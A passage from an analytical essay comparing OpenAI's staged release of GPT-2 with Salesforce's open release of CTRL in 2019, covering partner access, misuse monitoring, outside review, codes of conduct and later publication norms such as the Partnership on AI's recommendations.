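OpenAI could give defenders access without giving it to everyone. Its four research partners signed non-commercial agreements or used the larger models through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell found that readers often noticed errors in GPT-2's news stories but explained them away because the stories seemed plausible. The Middlebury team found that fine-tuning hid most of GPT-2's extremist text from Grover's detector. But since the detector almost never flagged human writing, even one or two flagged texts in a hundred could be reason to suspect an account or network.

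Researchers could have made these discoveries with an open model too, and probably more of them would have tried. But the delay let OpenAI learn these things before taking a step it could not reverse. The procedure was slow, and it left OpenAI to decide who counted as a defender. Solaiman and colleagues describe extensive negotiations with possible partners and concede that they found no standard way of sharing a model. They also worry that private sharing could disadvantage researchers with little computing power.

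In November, OpenAI made a concession that came close to Salesforce's position. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy. Determined people could replicate GPT-2 whether or not OpenAI released it, they argued, because OpenAI had already described the model and published a smaller version. This fits the companion paper's complaint that the announcement had given away the most important fact. The delay may still have made sense in February, when OpenAI did not know how soon other laboratories would publish similar systems.

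OpenAI also found very little misuse, at least on the public forums it could watch. It saw a few explicit plans to misuse GPT-2, but the people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by the middle of May. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

Both sides can explain why little misuse was visible. Withholding the larger versions may have prevented harm, GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or skilled attackers may have used it without attracting attention. The lack of visible misuse is about equally probable under all three explanations, so it does not favour any of them. Comparing the policies would require knowing how much misuse an immediate release of the full GPT-2 would have caused in the same months, which nobody can observe.

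A quiet first year is also weak evidence about later ones. Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, looked back on the decision in a 2024 essay that Willison quotes, and compared such forecasts to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

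## Salesforce's precautions and the response to them

Salesforce's researchers did not think they could foresee every use of CTRL. In the paper's ethics section, Keskar and colleagues write that most innovations are unexpected and hard to forecast. They therefore took some precautions before the release, directed others at users, and planned to watch what followed.

They based these steps on the companion paper, in which Varshney and colleagues criticise four features of AI governance and suggest a remedy for each. The precautions match the remedies roughly as follows:

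| Criticism | Suggested remedy | Precaution for CTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Developers regulate themselves | Wide participation in decisions | Review by outside experts |
| Governance stops at the moment of release | Foresight about how models change as they spread | Exercise in imagining misuse |
| Only developers carry responsibility | Responsibility shared with users | Code of conduct, questions for users |
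| Developers try to settle everything in advance | Monitoring and correction | Email address for reports |

### Outside advice

The Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit body of companies and civil-society groups, was drafting guidance in 2019 on publishing AI research that people could misuse. Salesforce's accounts of PAI's role in the release differ. According to the paper, PAI experts reviewed CTRL before its release. In the README, Keskar and colleagues say only that they considered a preview of PAI's unpublished project. In the blog post, Salesforce mentions "input" from PAI experts and from external members of its Ethical Use Advisory Council. The council does not appear in the paper.

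None of these texts reports what the advisers said, whether any of them objected, or whether Salesforce changed its plans as a result. The texts also don't mention the advisers having any power to delay or stop the release. According to Solaiman and colleagues, Salesforce was itself a partner organisation of PAI, the body it was consulting.

The CTRL paper's claim that this review replaced self-governance is therefore too strong. In the companion paper, Varshney and colleagues want to diversify "the inputs to and the delivery of governance", but the CTRL paper mentions only the inputs.

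Salesforce could hardly have handed the decision to anyone else in 2019. Even after the CTRL release, a standing pool of expert advisers was only an idea in the Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*. The pool might include security specialists, social scientists, members of affected communities and science-fiction writers. The advisers would sign non-disclosure agreements so that companies need not worry about leaks to competitors. Researchers who followed their advice might receive a certificate.

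This pool, too, would only have given advice. Researchers at Stanford University later proposed an independent board to review releases. To be a real alternative to self-governance, such a board would need the power to delay a release, or at least a duty to publish its reasons, so that a developer who ignored it would have to explain why.

OpenAI contributed to the same PAI project, co-hosted a discussion for it, and worked with PAI on staged release and internal review. Yet Salesforce and OpenAI reached opposite decisions that year about models of similar size. PAI's process may have helped both companies think through the decision, but it evidently did not determine whether they published.

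### Imagining misuse

Before the release, the CTRL team also tried to imagine how people might use the model maliciously. They used scenario planning, describing several plausible long-term futures for science, technology and society. They considered what was possible instead of estimating probabilities because, in their view, formal risk assessment relies on such estimates and has a poor record of predicting the most profound effects of new technology.

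A list of possibilities helps in designing precautions, but it is not enough for deciding whether to publish. Almost any text generator could help someone write propaganda. The decision depends on how likely that is and how much the release would add to what propagandists can already do, and the exercise set both questions aside.

The team did not publish its scenarios. In the blog post, Salesforce names only general dangers: generated text could influence economic, political and social decisions, and falsely attributing a text to someone could harm them.

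Varshney and colleagues wanted to combine foresight with what they call a compositional calculus, a set of rules for working out the properties of a combined or modified model from the properties of its parts. Cryptographers have such rules for their systems, but AI researchers had none. Two components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and fine-tuning may change how a model behaves. Without a calculus like this, nobody could derive the behaviour of a fine-tuned CTRL from tests of the original, so the team had to imagine the effects of the changes that mattered most.

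### Appeals to users

The code of conduct is a short passage in the README, directly after the licence. In it, Salesforce asks people not to use the software to promote or profit from "violence, hate, and division", human-rights abuses, environmental destruction, or harm to people's physical and mental health.

These terms are broad, but they do not mention deception. Someone who used CTRL to sell fake product reviews or write phishing emails could plausibly claim to have followed them all. Political disinformation might count as promoting division, though this is not explicit in the code. The code is a poor match for the misuses that OpenAI had listed in February, most of which involve deceiving people.

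Salesforce modelled the code on the Do No Harm and Just World licences, whose terms include ethical conditions. CTRL's own licence allows any use, however, and Keskar and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that the code has no legal force. They hoped it would reduce unintended harm by encouraging people to reflect when deciding how to use the model. That is a reasonable aim for well-meaning users, but the code offers no protection against other users.

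The README also lists seven questions from PAI's early draft, including "How would a science fiction author turn your research into a dystopian story?" Another is about which communities the technology will "negatively affect" and whether some groups would suffer disproportionately. The list looks hastily put together, since "Who will use it?" appears twice.

PAI wrote the questions for researchers deciding whether to publish, which is why they refer to "your research". They suit a user who fine-tunes CTRL and plans to release the result better than one who only wants to generate text.

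According to the paper, the README includes a request for users to email their answers to Salesforce. The README as of April 2020 contains the questions but only a request that users report what they are using the software for. Salesforce did not publish its own answers, although the team had discussed the questions when deciding on the release. The answers would have shown outsiders how it weighed the risks. There is some reason not to publish them, because a list of harms might suggest ways to cause them, as the Partnership on AI points out. It suggests that researchers could submit such a discussion privately to a conference, but Salesforce was publishing online by itself.

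The code of conduct and the questions both draw on the companion paper's idea of shared responsibility. Varshney and colleagues object to treating developers as a "moral crumple zone" that absorbs all the blame for outcomes they only partly control. Someone who turns a general model into a tool for harassment does deserve much of the blame. But Salesforce let people download the model anonymously and gave them a code they were free to ignore, so it had no way to hold such a person to account and in practice could act mostly on its own share of the responsibility.

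Salesforce also asked users to write appropriate documentation for high-stakes applications, although CTRL itself did not yet have a model card. In the companion paper, Varshney and colleagues are sceptical of such cards, noting that the cards do not show how fine-tuning changes a model's safety and have no expiry date even though the world keeps changing.

### Monitoring after the release

Varshney and colleagues compare governance that relies on advance planning to dead reckoning, in which a navigator works out the whole course beforehand. They would add feedback, so that developers can correct the course as they learn more. As an example, they cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which monitors medicines after they go on sale and issues recall notices for those that prove unsafe.

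Salesforce set up the address ctrl-monitoring@salesforce.com and asked CTRL users to write in about their applications. Keskar and colleagues say they would combine these reports with "active observations" of their own, but do not describe those observations. The emails alone would have given a very selective picture, since a student with an interesting project might write to Salesforce but a spammer would not. A registration form, like the one Grover's developers had used for their largest model, would at least have produced a list of people who had the weights.

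The README's updates, which run to April 2020, cover new software and the model card, but not how people were using CTRL, how many had written in, or whether anyone had misused it.

OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-2 had large gaps too, but OpenAI published its methods and findings. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential attackers into three groups: people with little skill, programmers who could build malicious products such as spam tools, and well-funded organisations such as state-sponsored groups. This let them specify that their monitoring of public forums covered threats from the first two groups.

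A developer also needs some way to respond to feedback. A drug regulator can order a product off the shelves, but Salesforce could not recall weights that people had already copied. If it had discovered serious misuse, it could have warned the public, improved its guidance, stopped adding tools or been more careful with its next model. OpenAI had the same options and could also have held back the next version of GPT-2. On this point, the staged release that Varshney and colleagues criticise fits their own proposal better than the release of CTRL does.

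### Reactions in 2019

OpenAI responded to CTRL mildly. In their November report, Solaiman and colleagues list it with the work of other developers, including more cautious ones such as Hugging Face, which had decided not to publish some of its internal models. They note that Salesforce released its "more controllable" model with an analysis of the social implications of such models. That analysis is the companion paper, but they do not mention its criticism of OpenAI in this passage.

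In a footnote, Solaiman and colleagues say that several PAI partners were already trying out processes based on PAI's project, and they cite Salesforce's decision to publish CTRL as an example. OpenAI was apparently willing to count an immediate release as part of the same effort to develop responsible norms, though it did not assess whether the trial had worked.

*Import AI*, a newsletter on AI research and policy by OpenAI's Jack Clark, did not mention CTRL in issues 162 to 171, which ran from about the start of September to early November 2019. Those issues covered other language models, and one discussed publication norms at some length. In that issue, Clark quoted the law professor Rebecca Crootof, who wanted researchers to imagine dark futures for their work until doing so became second nature. Salesforce had just carried out an exercise of this kind, but Crootof's article was about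 GPT-2 and was not a response to CTRL.

The same issue describes a collection of manipulated videos that Facebook had released for research on detecting deepfakes, a project OpenAI also cited as an example of PAI's influence. Researchers had to register to get the videos, and Clark comments that even a slight hurdle can do a lot to reduce bad behaviour. Salesforce did not require registration for CTRL.

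Other coverage was mostly about what the model could do. Analytics India Magazine explained control codes and repeated the claim about CTRL's size. The Czech site alphai.cz (2019) tested the model in October. When prompted for the meaning of life, CTRL output "life", and it gave nickel as a metal more expensive than gold. The site also links to a September article on CTRL and fake news, so at least one outsider had discussed its possible misuse within weeks of the release.

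The precautions appear to have drawn little direct reaction. One possible reason is that CTRL came out after the students' replica of GPT-2, when releasing another model of this size no longer seemed remarkable. OpenAI had also announced GPT-2 with a dramatic warning, while Salesforce introduced CTRL as a research tool.

### Later proposals and practice

The Partnership on AI (PAI) published its recommendations, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, on 6 May 2021. The introduction cites GPT-2's staged release as a pilot for responsible publication, along with new requirements at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It does not cite CTRL, even though OpenAI had called CTRL's release a trial of PAI's process.

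PAI had found little agreement among researchers. Some thought that the consequences of their work were not their responsibility, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do. PAI asks researchers to report their motivation, the possible consequences and the computing power they used, and to make discussing consequences routine. It wants research leaders to review consequences earlier and to praise staff who identify problems. It also wants conferences to consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

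Salesforce had already done some of what PAI recommended. The CTRL paper has an ethics section and states how much computing the training took. Keskar and colleagues say that their foresight exercise took place before the release, but not whether it came before the training. The timing matters because a team with a finished model has a strong incentive to publish it. PAI's advice to conferences would not have affected CTRL, because Salesforce put the paper and the weights online without waiting for peer review. In 2021, PAI still listed creating advisory bodies as future work.

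PAI also describes several options between immediate release and permanent secrecy. A developer can wait until safeguards are ready, publish in stages, announce a release date in advance, or set a date to reconsider. It can also wait for an event, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. If OpenAI had followed this last option, it would probably have released the full GPT-2 in late August 2019, when the students' replica appeared, or at the latest after CTRL in September.

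In 2023, Irene Solaiman, lead author on OpenAI's GPT-2 report, arranged the options for releasing a model on a gradient from fully closed, through staged release and various kinds of hosted access, to downloadable and fully open. CTRL counts as downloadable rather than fully open because Salesforce did not release the training data.

Some developers have since made limits on use legally binding. The licence for BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022 by an international group of researchers, prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same limits. This gives the developer a legal claim that Salesforce lacked, although someone still has to find breaches of the licence. CTRL's terms have become less clear, because a 2025 notice limits the release to research while the licence still allows commercial use.

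OpenAI returned to releasing open weights in 2025, but it still withholds its strongest models, as do other leading American laboratories. The best downloadable models now come mostly from Chinese developers, and many American companies use them. A laboratory that withholds its weights today is therefore in much the same position as OpenAI was in September 2019, with capable models available elsewhere.
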